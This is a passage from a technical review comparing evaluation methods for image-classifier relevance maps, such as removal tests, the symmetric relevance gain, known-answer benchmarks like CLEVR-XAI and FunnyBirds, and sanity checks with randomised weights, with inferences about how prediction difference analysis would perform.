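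The experiment proves that a high insertion score is not enough to establish faithfulness. It does not show that rerouting explains the usual methods' scores, and the figures for Grad-CAM suggest otherwise. The channel test is also limited, because setting channels to zero can put the network into an unnatural state and no threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable results. For the vision transformer, the researchers hid image patches instead of switching off channels. The optimised maps kept 45% of their score and AttnLRP's kept 47%, so the test could not distinguish between them.

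### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

Anyone running a removal test must choose a filler, how many pixels to remove at each step and whether to rescale the maps. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show that a researcher can make these choices to favour a particular method. They took settings already common in published work (three fillers, three step sizes, and maps with or without rescaling) and searched the 18 combinations for the one that most helped a chosen method against its rivals.

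The table gives deletion scores for handwritten digits; lower scores are better. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs after many removals.

| Method | Random noise as filler | Blur as filler |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

When a removal test replaces pixels with noise, gradient saliency ranks first and LRP last, but when it blurs them, LRP ranks first. A paper that reported only one of these rankings would look normal. On a set of chest X-rays, changing the replacement could put any of the three methods first.

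The ImageNet ranking seemed more resistant to attempts to favour a method. Gradient saliency stayed first in all three, although its margin over Kernel SHAP shrank to 0.45 (74.21 against 74.66). This evidence is weaker than it appears because the test used only 100 photographs and the search looked for a favourable gap between scores, not a change of winner. LRP also had a better average rank than gradient saliency across all the ImageNet settings, so it must have beaten gradient saliency in some of them.

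Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging ranks over all the settings as a safeguard. Across the four datasets, on a scale where lower is better, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and gradient saliency 0.41. The standard deviations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, too large for the gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP to mean much. Averaging takes far more computation than a single test, and someone must still choose which settings to include. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. Results also may not carry over to new data. Gevaert and colleagues compared methods on eight datasets, found that scores varied significantly between datasets, and recommend rerunning the tests for each use.

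## Measured comparisons of the methods

Zintgraf and colleagues published no faithfulness scores for PDA in 2017. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared a simplified version of PDA with LRP, several gradient maps and Shapley values in removal tests. The same three researchers wrote *PredDiff*, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their own method did slightly worse than LRP, which makes that part of the result easier to trust, although they also thank Klaus-Robert Müller, one of LRP's developers, for comments.

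### Forty removal tests on 100 photographs

Before comparing methods, Blücher and colleagues examined how much the design of a removal test affects its result. They took 100 random ImageNet photographs and built 40 versions of the test from every combination of these choices:

- **Filler:** the dataset's average colour, pixels from a random training image, a flat colour taken from the photograph itself, classical inpainting, or a diffusion model.
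- **Number of regions:** 25, 100, 500 or 5,000.
- **Network:** two ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture but different training procedures.

Each test ranked LRP, gradient times input, gradient saliency, integrated gradients and a random map. The tests included gradient saliency and integrated gradients both with and without averaging over noisy copies of the image. For methods that score single pixels, the tests used the average score within each region.

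Removing the most relevant regions first gave 17 different rankings across the 40 tests, and removing the least relevant first gave 23. Three of the methods and two of the fillers are enough to show this disagreement.

| Filler | Removed first | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | Most relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient saliency |
| Training image | Least relevant | LRP | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients |
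| Diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient saliency |

Integrated gradients comes either first or last, depending on choices that have nothing to do with the maps.

### How far a filler misleads the classifier

Blücher and colleagues scored the fillers to find out which tests can be trusted. They removed regions in random order and averaged the classifier's probability for its original class over the whole process. They call the result the R-OMS score, for "reference out-of-model-scope". The score is high if the classifier keeps recognising the photograph as regions disappear, and low if the filler quickly disrupts the prediction, whichever regions it covers.

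The diffusion model consistently scored highest. Replacing pixels with ones from training images made the probability fall steeply, even though every replacement came from a real photograph. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to the replacements contradicting the rest of the picture, so that the network can no longer use the remaining parts.

A high score could also mean that the diffusion model had repainted the missing object, as DeepFill did with the freight car. A result on a vision transformer suggests that this is not the main reason for high scores. Leaving out tokens, which cannot restore a missing object, gave nearly the same scores as diffusion and similar activations inside the network.

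The three simple fillers misled the network less when the regions were large, while both kinds of inpainting worked better when the regions were small. Cutting regions along the outlines of objects improved results with the simple fillers but worsened them with inpainting. Overall, the choice of filler mattered most and the shape of the regions least.

The R-OMS score accounts for much of the disagreement between rankings. When tests removed the most relevant regions first, the score had a correlation of 0.79 with how closely a test agreed with the most common ranking. When they removed the least relevant first, the correlation was only 0.45, and the number of regions was a slightly better predictor, at 0.53. In tests with low R-OMS scores, the random map beat established methods in both removal orders, much as random masking had beaten Grad-CAM in Wang and Wang's experiment.

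### The symmetric relevance gain

The R-OMS score, $R$, also limits how well a test can separate good maps from bad ones. Removing the most relevant regions first should give an area below $R$, and removing the least relevant first should give an area above it. Since the area lies between 0 and 1, the first improvement cannot exceed $R$ and the second cannot exceed $1 - R$.

For example, with a misleading filler for which $R$ is 0.2, removing the most relevant regions first can improve a good map's score by at most 0.2, while removing the least relevant first can improve it by up to 0.8. With a gentler filler for which $R$ is 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. The experiments followed this pattern. The spread between methods correlated with the R-OMS score at 0.88 when the most relevant regions were removed first, and at −0.92 when the least relevant were.

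The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) adds the two improvements, so that $R$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = \big(R - \mathrm{Del}_{\text{most first}}\big) + \big(\mathrm{Del}_{\text{least first}} - R\big) = \mathrm{Del}_{\text{least first}} - \mathrm{Del}_{\text{most first}}$$

A random map scores zero on average, and no map can score more than 1. Across the same 40 tests, the SRG gave only 7 different rankings, which differed in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. LRP's score also became much steadier, with a variance across the tests of 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate improvements.

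Blücher (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Towards scalable and transparent ML algorithms*, describes the ranking as consistent regardless of the filler. Seven different rankings are a large improvement on 17 and 23, but they still fall short of full consistency, and all 40 tests used one dataset and one architecture. Consistency may be harder to achieve with more varied data and models. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-Based Explanations* compared eight methods on six architectures and four datasets, and found that earlier attempts at consistent evaluation did no better than simple baselines in those settings.

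A consistent score can also fail to distinguish maps that really differ. In the earlier example of the two geese, every ranking of the four regions has an SRG of zero, the same as a random map. If a map's top two regions belong to one goose, its bottom two belong to the other, and removing either pair leaves one goose complete. If the top two come from different geese, so do the bottom two, and removing either pair spoils both geese. The two areas are therefore always equal, so the SRG doesn't reflect the different strengths of the heads-first and left-goose maps.

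### Prediction difference, LRP and gradients in one table

For the final comparison, Blücher and colleagues used the standard ResNet-50 and only 25 regions, so that their estimates of the Shapley values could converge. They included ArchAttribute, which adds one region to a completely covered image, whereas PDA removes one from a complete image.

The first column below gives the SRG when the test fills removed regions with classical inpainting. The second gives the improvement over random removal when the test removes the most relevant regions first and fills them with a diffusion model. The columns have different scales. For methods that need a filler to produce their maps, brackets show which one they used.

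| Map | SRG, inpainting test | Most-first gain, diffusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.47 (inpainting) | 0.22 (training images) |
| Shapley values | 0.40 (average colour) | 0.20 (average colour) |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Prediction difference | 0.33 (inpainting) | 0.18 (training images) |
| Gradient saliency, smoothed | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.25 (inpainting) | 0.19 (training images) |
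| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

These scores come from the January 2024 preprint. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper later that year, and the abstract of that version has the same conclusions about the 40 tests.

The results only partly support Blücher and colleagues' conclusion that removal methods are significantly more faithful than methods that score pixels. It holds for Shapley values in the first column, even with the average colour, the worst filler they tried. But LRP scores above the other two removal methods, prediction difference and ArchAttribute, in each column, and in the diffusion test it is only 0.01 behind the best Shapley values. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge that LRP is in the same range as prediction difference and needs only one backward pass. With 100 photographs and no error bars, a gap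 of 0.02 between these two methods means little, so it seems safest to treat them as equal.

The gap between Shapley values and prediction difference is more informative because, in the first column, both methods used the same inpainting and differed only in which combinations of regions they examined. Prediction difference, which removes each region from the complete image, scored 0.33, and ArchAttribute, which adds each region to an empty image, scored 0.25. Shapley values also average over the combinations in between, and they scored 0.47. One would expect this result if regions of a photograph often carry overlapping evidence. It reverses the result of the same researchers' 2021 simulation, which used a function that could not saturate.

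Among the gradient methods, gradient times input scored barely better than a random map. Taking absolute values before averaging raised its score to 0.19, which suggests that positive and negative pixel scores had been cancelling out within the large regions. The same change barely affected the score for integrated gradients (0.24), and averaging over noisy copies lowered it to 0.12.

Blücher and colleagues were surprised that plain gradient saliency beat integrated gradients, which has a stronger theoretical justification. The result is also surprising because saliency measures sensitivity, whereas methods that measure contributions should score better on a removal test. They suspect that averaging gradients over a region gives a clear enough signal of its relevance. They tried only an all-zero reference image for integrated gradients, so a different reference might have changed the ranking.

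ResNet-50 uses only ReLU activation functions, so LRP with the basic rule would have produced practically the same maps as gradient times input, and the same low score of about 0.05. LRP scored 0.35 because of its other propagation rules.

### The version of prediction difference in the test

The method in that table differs from the one Zintgraf and colleagues published. It uses 25 non-overlapping regions of about 2,000 pixels each, twenty times the area of a 10-by-10 patch. It also scores regions with log ratios instead of weights of evidence, but this does not affect a removal test, which uses only the order of the regions.

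A more important change is that classical inpainting fills a given gap the same way every time, which turns prediction difference into occlusion with an inpainted filler. The score of 0.33 could equally be labelled an occlusion score. The version in the diffusion test drew samples, but from random training images, which is marginal sampling. Neither column measures what PDA gains from averaging over conditional samples, which is how it differs from occlusion.

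Prediction difference also used the same filler as the first test, which gives any removal method a circular advantage. Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage for Shapley values. In the inpainting test, Shapley values made with inpainting scored 0.048 higher than those made with training images and 0.070 higher than those made with the average colour. In the average-colour test, Shapley values made with the average colour scored only 0.001 higher than those made with training images, but 0.044 higher than those made with inpainting.

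There is no equivalent check for prediction difference. If it lost as much as Shapley values did in the inpainting test, its score would drop to between 0.26 and 0.28, below that of smoothed gradient saliency. The diffusion test gives this estimate some support. The map and the test used different fillers, and prediction difference tied with smoothed gradient saliency at 0.18.

Blücher's thesis argues in favor of PDA that removing only the region of interest keeps the altered image close to the original, so the classifier's output on it should be more reliable than when half the image is missing. This is a good reason to trust the individual measurements, but it does not help with redundant regions, where Shapley values seem to have gained their lead.

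### LRP and gradients on vision transformers

More recent tests mostly use vision transformers. Su and Luo tested their BiCAM method on ViT-B/16, a standard transformer that divides an image into 196 patches. They set the patches to zero one at a time, in both orders, and subtracted the area for one order from the area for the other, the same formula as the SRG.

On ImageNet, BiCAM, the researchers' own method, scored 0.38. AG-CAM, which combines attention weights with gradients for the class, scored 0.37, and an LRP-based method for transformers scored 0.34. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers without using the class, scored 0.27. BiCAM also came first on two other datasets. Its lead on ImageNet came entirely from the test that removes the least relevant patches first. AG-CAM did slightly better when the most relevant patches were removed first.

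Su and Luo chose BiCAM's temperature, which controls how sharply attention concentrates, mainly for how well the maps matched the outlines of objects. It counts in their favour that they did not tune it to win the removal test. On the VOC dataset, raising the temperature from 2 to 3 would have improved the removal score from 0.463 to 0.490 but cut the overlap with the objects from 0.37 to 0.21. The maps would have been more faithful, meaning better at predicting the effect of removal, but less plausible to a person.

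Trędowicz and colleagues compared more methods on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. In the deletion test, they replaced pixels with the average colour, starting with the least relevant, and measured the area under the curve. In the ROAD test, they kept only the top 10% of pixels and recorded the probability of the class. Higher scores are better in both tests. LeGrad and DAVE are recent gradient-based methods for transformers, and SEAMS is the researchers' own method, which searches for a sufficient set of pixels.

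| Map | Deletion, ViT | Deletion, DeiT | ROAD, ViT | ROAD, DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 62.1 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 63.4 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| AttnLRP | 54.8 | 46.1 | 54.8 | 50.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Gradient times input | 41.7 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 45.1 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

SEAMS scores best in every column, but both tests give high scores to maps whose top pixels can sustain the prediction alone, and SEAMS searches for such pixels. Jacek Tabor co-wrote both SEAMS and DAVE, which comes second in three of the four columns. Comparisons between methods in which the researchers had no stake are more useful. AttnLRP and integrated gradients differ by at most 4 points in every column, while scores vary far more between images (the standard deviations for these two methods lie between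 22 and 39). The clear lead LRP had over integrated gradients on ResNet-50 has largely disappeared here.

The order of the gradient methods has also changed. Smoothed gradients do better than integrated gradients on ResNet-50 but much worse on ViT-B/16. The network may not be the cause, because the tests differ in many other respects. For example, Blücher and colleagues scored 25 large regions, whereas Trędowicz and colleagues ranked single pixels. Even within the same study, LeGrad is 17 points better than AttnLRP in the deletion test on DeiT but 23 points worse in the ROAD test. An older LRP method for transformers was level with AttnLRP in the deletion test on ViT-B/16 (55.7) but much worse in the ROAD test (30.8).

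Trędowicz and colleagues also applied SEAMS to photographs of premature babies' retinas. The example maps follow the blood vessels and the edge of the area the vessels have reached, features doctors would find relevant. The maps are therefore plausible, but a removal test against other methods is still needed to establish whether they are faithful.

*AtomEx* (2026) tests whether regions with positive scores support the class. It replaced these regions with pixels from another image and measured how far the class's logit fell relative to the highest other logit. The control was a replacement of the same shape elsewhere in the photograph. Replacing regions chosen by AttnLRP caused a larger fall than the control in 84% of cases for beagles and 85% for school buses, where chance would give 50%. For the paper's own method, the figures were 66% and 63%. Although these results cover only two classes,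 they are fairly strong evidence that AttnLRP's positive regions do support the class, especially since they come from researchers whose own method did worse.

*MambaLIFT* (2026), which explains a network called VMamba, ranks pixels in its removal test by the size of their scores, ignoring sign. It fixed its settings and its main filler, the average colour, before running the test on 1,000 held-out images, which is a useful safeguard against choosing settings to favour a method. It then repeated the test with blurring.

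### Removal methods on current networks

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It subtracts deletion scores from insertion scores and averages the results over black, grey and blurred fillers. With the same filler in both tests, this difference is again effectively the SRG.

Two of the methods tested, TIS and ViT-CX, work by removal. TIS leaves out sets of tokens, so it needs no filler to make its map, and ViT-CX measures the effect of individual patches on the output. AHA, the researchers' own method, is a separate network trained to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. It can also refine each map with a few more optimisation steps on that image.

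| Map | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | Seconds per map, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| LeGrad | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| ViT-CX | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.860 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.251 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

AHA comes first only after refinement, which optimises an approximation of the test score on the image being explained. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are only proxies for the quality of an explanation. They also tested other measures, including two that dim the photograph according to the map. On those two, TIS still scored better than the refined AHA on ViT-B/16.

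The result for TIS is the best recent support for removal methods. TIS beat every gradient method in the comparison by a wide margin. It uses no filler, so it cannot have benefited from using the same one as the test, but it still defines relevance as the test does, by the effect of removal. Removal does not guarantee a good score, since ViT-CX, also a removal method, did no better than LeGrad. ViT-CX also took over a hundred times as long. The comparison did not include LRP or the original form of occlusion.

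Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, designed a convolutional network whose last feature maps also serve as relevance maps, and proved that these are identical to the network's Grad-CAM maps. In a test that removed a growing percentage of pixels, the maps did worse than RISE and K-Occlusion, a form of occlusion. This result is more persuasive than a typical first place because it counts against the researchers' own method. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2026) reports the more usual result that its own tool, ReX, which needs only the classifier's outputs, outperformed the other tools on insertion.

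Su and Luo, Trędowicz and colleagues, and Schinagl and colleagues did not test PDA or any other map made by averaging over conditional samples. On a transformer, TIS may be the closest method to PDA. Blücher and colleagues found that a network responds to missing tokens much as it does to regions filled by a diffusion model. If that is also true when only one region is missing, an analyst could leave out a few tokens at a time and get roughly the map that PDA would produce with a very good sampler, using only one run per region. The tables published by Blücher and colleagues do not include such a map.

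## Tests with known answers and tests with randomised networks

Because removal tests on photographs have no known correct answer, some researchers build images or training sets in which they know what should matter, and check whether a map marks it. Others keep the image and randomise the network, since a map that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned. PDA did well on one test with a known answer, the 25-input function on which it beat Shapley values, but that test involved no images.

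### Questions that pick out one object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a network that answers questions about pictures. Each computer-rendered picture shows three to ten coloured solids on a plain grey floor. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" concerns only one of them, so the map should mark only that sphere. Another question about the same picture requires a different map, so the test exposes methods that mark whatever stands out.

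Each map received two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that falls on the right object. Rank accuracy is the share of the top-scoring pixels that lie on the object, counting as many pixels as the object contains. If the object covers 200 pixels and 150 of the map's top 200 lie on it, the rank accuracy is 0.75. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly, and the table covers only the questions it got right.

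| Map | Mass on the right object | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, positive-only rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
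| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Integrated gradients almost never marked the floor, so most of its errors were on the wrong objects. Gradient saliency put a third of its relevance on the floor. Its mass accuracy was much higher on objects of more than 1,000 pixels, at 0.82, compared with 0.91 for LRP.

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same answers they used to score it. The settings greatly affected the scores. Integrated gradients scored 0.27 with a black reference image instead of one in the average colour. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 with the amount of noise its inventors recommend, and LRP did very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer. An analyst with an ordinary photograph has no known answers to use for tuning. Samek, a co-author, also helped to develop LRP, although the team tuned every method.

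The best version of LRP used the positive-only rule in all hidden layers and a special rule for the pixels. Arras and colleagues contrast this result with Sixt and colleagues' finding that such maps ignore the later layers, and suggest that the problem may appear only in networks deeper than their 12-layer one. But a new question changes the activations inside the network, which LRP uses to divide relevance, so the map can move to another object even if the backward pass carries no information about the answer. The two results are compatible because Sixt and colleagues kept the activations fixed and changed only the class.

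The benchmark assumes that the network uses only the object in the question. It might also use the object's shadow, which lies outside the outline, or compare sizes to identify the "tiny" sphere. To check, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, whose answers depend only on the object itself. The scores hardly changed (0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for integrated gradients), and they took this as support for the assumption. That support is limited, because the check infers what the network uses from the maps under test. It would be more direct to change the other objects and see whether the network's answer stays the same.

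Arras and colleagues tested neither occlusion nor PDA, so the predictions here are inferred from the methods' definitions. Occlusion should remove objects unusually cleanly and give the floor low scores, because a grey square would resemble the grey floor. PDA should also give the floor low scores, because neighbouring pixels predict each floor patch well. But a patch inside a cyan sphere is just as predictable, and the rest of the sphere still shows the colour, so PDA's scores on the object would be low too. Its mass accuracy could still be high, because that depends only on the proportion of relevance that falls on the object. However, the local Gaussian produces false texture on smooth surfaces, which could lower mass accuracy because even slight relevance adds up across a large floor.

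### Birds with removable parts

Before their single-patch removal test, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth built *FunnyBirds* (2023), a benchmark in which removal needs no filler. Its birds are computer models with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The part designs allow 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as species. To remove a beak, the software renders the scene again without it, leaving no grey patch or seam. Half of the 50,000 training images could lack parts, so the training already covered such birds.

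The main test of faithfulness works like the single-patch test, except that Hesse and colleagues removed parts instead of patches. They also rescaled the rank correlation so that 1 means the same order and 0.5 means no relation. To test class sensitivity, they picked two other species that each shared a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The map for each species should give more weight to the pair that species shares with the bird, and guessing would again score 0.5.

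| Map | Part order: ResNet-50 | Part order: VGG-16 | Part order: ViT-B/16 | Class test: ResNet-50 | Class test: VGG-16 | Class test: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
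| LRP for transformers | – | – | 0.74 | – | – | 0.95 |

These figures come from the *FunnyBirds* supplement. The comparison leaves out plain gradient saliency and sliding-square occlusion. RISE, which covers random parts of the image, is the closest method to occlusion in the table. It ordered the parts best on the vision transformer, where its score corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58, but on ResNet-50 it did little better than gradient times input. LRP came close to RISE on the transformer and was much more sensitive to the class. Retraining the networks once changed the part-order scores by at most 0.031 for the two gradient methods checked, so the larger gaps are probably real.

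Every method was weakest on correctness. Most found the important parts, but none ranked them reliably. ResNet-50 classified every test image correctly, yet no map made for the standard network scored above 0.59.

FunnyBirds depends less than CLEVR-XAI on the assumption that the network learned what its designers intended, because the drops in the logit come from the network itself. But like the single-patch test, it assumes that each part contributes independently, which is misleading if either the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify a species.

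Hesse and colleagues did not test PDA either, so what follows is again inferred from its definition. Since only 50 of the 2,592 combinations exist, four parts usually determine the fifth. A perfect conditional sampler conditioned on the rest of the bird would therefore put the missing beak back. If the altered training images were equally likely to have any number of parts removed, from none to five, only about one bird in 36 with the other four parts would lack its beak. With ten samples, about three beaks in four would be restored in all ten and score zero, however much the network relied on them. The local Gaussian does not capture the species and would smear nearby colours over the beak, which is closer to removing it, so this worse sampler would probably score better on the benchmark.

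### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can be more certain of what a network relies on if they add a cue, such as a particular background, to every training image of one class so that the network learns to use it. Showing the cue with a different object then tests whether the network does use it, as switching the backgrounds did for the waterbirds. If it does, a faithful map should mark the cue.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested explanation methods on four planted faults: a background shortcut, mislabelled training examples, reset weights and test images unlike the training data. The methods could identify the background shortcut but could not conclusively separate normal training examples from mislabelled ones. The background result is encouraging for maps in general, since a map that was merely plausible would leave the background out.

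A shortcut is easier to find when the analyst knows what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines the harder case, in which the analyst doesn't know the cue, and concludes that these explanations may be ineffective. A map can mark the right pixels without helping people find the fault. The paper cites earlier work in which people struggled to diagnose a model's errors from such explanations. In one of the studies it describes, LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

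*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) followed the 2020 design and trained another network with a known shortcut, to check whether a faithfulness test could pick the right method in advance. It judged a squared, smoothed version of integrated gradients the most promising for exposing the shortcut. One network is weak evidence for that method, but it is sensible to plant a fault similar to the one you are worried about and use whichever map reveals it.

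PDA's likely result has to be inferred. A small tag that fits inside one window should stand out if the sampler rarely draws it. A sampler trained on the contaminated images is riskier. The tag always accompanies the class in those images, so a sampler that conditions on the object may redraw the tag and hide the shortcut, as an inpainter can restore a Samoyed's face. A background shortcut is even harder to detect. The sampler can predict each patch of grass from the grass around it, and the remaining grass may be enough for the network to classify the image, so both effects push the score towards zero. Training the sampler on clean images stops it from redrawing a tag, but a background shortcut also requires much larger windows.

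### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that needs no known answer. They made a map, replaced the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers and made the map again. They then randomised the layer below as well, and continued down the network until no learned weights remained. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

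Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed, so both methods passed. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the method of comparison. The rank correlation between maps fell to zero almost at once when signs were included but stayed high when they were ignored, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation.

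Multiplication by the input explains the outline, because even if the gradient is pure noise, gradient times input is a noisy copy of the photograph. The gradient of a random convolutional network can also trace outlines without this multiplication. Across a uniform area, neighbouring neurons switch on and off in the same pattern, so the derivatives are equal, but at an edge both the pattern and the derivatives change. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces pictures much like some relevance maps, which is strong evidence against judging maps by eye.

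*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same division. The methods that leave the gradient's backward pass unmodified all responded to scrambling. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question what the division means and argue that the tasks confound the result. In a typical photograph, the object that determines the label is also the most prominent, so a good map of a trained network will mark the same pixels as a map that shows only prominence. They built pictures containing two objects and trained one network to name the first and another to name the second. Guided backpropagation then passed, as did the plain gradient, because it marked the object that each network needed and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

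That design is better than the original because it varies what the network uses while keeping the image fixed. It is also a test with a known answer. But the tasks were simple, and passing them does not show that guided backpropagation is faithful on ImageNet.

### Why noise passes and good maps may not

Binder and colleagues' reply, part of which came up with LRP, includes a mathematical objection to the way the test compares maps. One common measure, structural similarity, contains the factor

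$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small area, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns of noise have zero covariance, which makes the factor nearly zero. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success in the test may have nothing to do with the weights.

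Binder and colleagues also prove, for a single neuron, that strong activations tend to dominate even when the weights above them are random. Suppose the neuron has two equally large groups of inputs, one at least ten times as strong as the other. When random weights make the strong group's contribution positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. In a ResNet-34, scrambling a single layer left the 1,000 logits clearly correlated with their original values. The LRP map barely changed, which was appropriate because the network's output had barely changed.

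Binder and colleagues accept that maps should change when the network's weights are randomised, but they object to using the amount of change to rank methods whose maps all change. It seems right to use the test only to reject methods whose maps never change, since a map that changes more is not necessarily better.

Hedström, Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) revised the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*; Weber and Lapuschkin had also worked on Binder's paper. The smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and scrambles the network from the bottom up so that no trained lower layers remain. Gradient methods did worse once averaging had removed their noise, while the scores of guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP hardly changed. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to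 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for a small part of that gap.

The efficient version makes only two maps, one before scrambling and one after every layer has been scrambled. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is low when most scores share a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The result is the relative increase:

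$$\frac{\xi(\text{scrambled}) - \xi(\text{original})}{\xi(\text{original})}$$

For example, an increase from 1.5 to 2.4 scores 0.6. A program that always returned noise would score about zero, so the new score fixes the worst flaw of the original. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. But the formula assumes that a random network should have a more complicated map, which may not be true for every method. In some settings, a random map still ranked above SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or LRP with the epsilon rule, though by small margins.

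Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliably each test behaved under small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, the efficient version was best in nine, the smooth version in seven and the original in none. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and no version scored above 0.74. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the network did, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test. No method was consistently best.

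The original procedure is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its own network's weights, starting from the top layer, found little similarity between the maps from before and after, and took this as a sign that the marked regions are the ones the model really uses. The low similarity supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

### Prediction difference on a scrambled network

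Adebayo and colleagues cite the 2017 PDA paper but did not test the method, and Hedström and colleagues did not include it among the ten they compared. Related methods have passed tests with randomised networks. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), maps made by learning what to mask grew less similar to the originals as more layers were randomised. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), the maps from every method compared lost their structure on a fully random network, although that network was small and the images were synthetic.

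PDA's behaviour can again only be inferred, but much of it follows from the definition. With the same sampled replacements, a PDA map depends only on the classifier's outputs for the original and altered images. Scrambling a layer cannot change the map if all those outputs stay the same, but it must change the window scores if it changes how the outputs respond to the replacements. PDA therefore cannot fail in the way guided backpropagation did. For ResNet-34 with one scrambled layer, the PDA map would probably stay fairly similar, and that would be correct.

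The map might still look familiar on a completely random network, because the sampler adds structure. In the logistic regression used earlier, suppose the difference between a pixel's value and the value predicted from its neighbours is 0.5 at the edge of a bird and 0.05 in the sky. Coefficients of 2 for the edge and 3 for the sky then give contributions of 1.0 and 0.15. Random coefficients of −1.5 and 2.5 give −0.75 and 0.125. The sign at the edge has flipped, but the score there is still much larger in magnitude, so the two maps would look alike if signs were ignored. Gradient times input showed the same pattern in 2018, for much the same reason.

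In its original form, the test would need 18 maps, the first and one for each of 17 stages. With the usual settings, these would take 8.3 million runs of the classifier for a single photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Randomising all the weights at once needs only two maps. A few more maps, each made with different random weights, would be useful because the average size of their scores at each pixel would show how much of a PDA map comes from the picture and the sampler alone.
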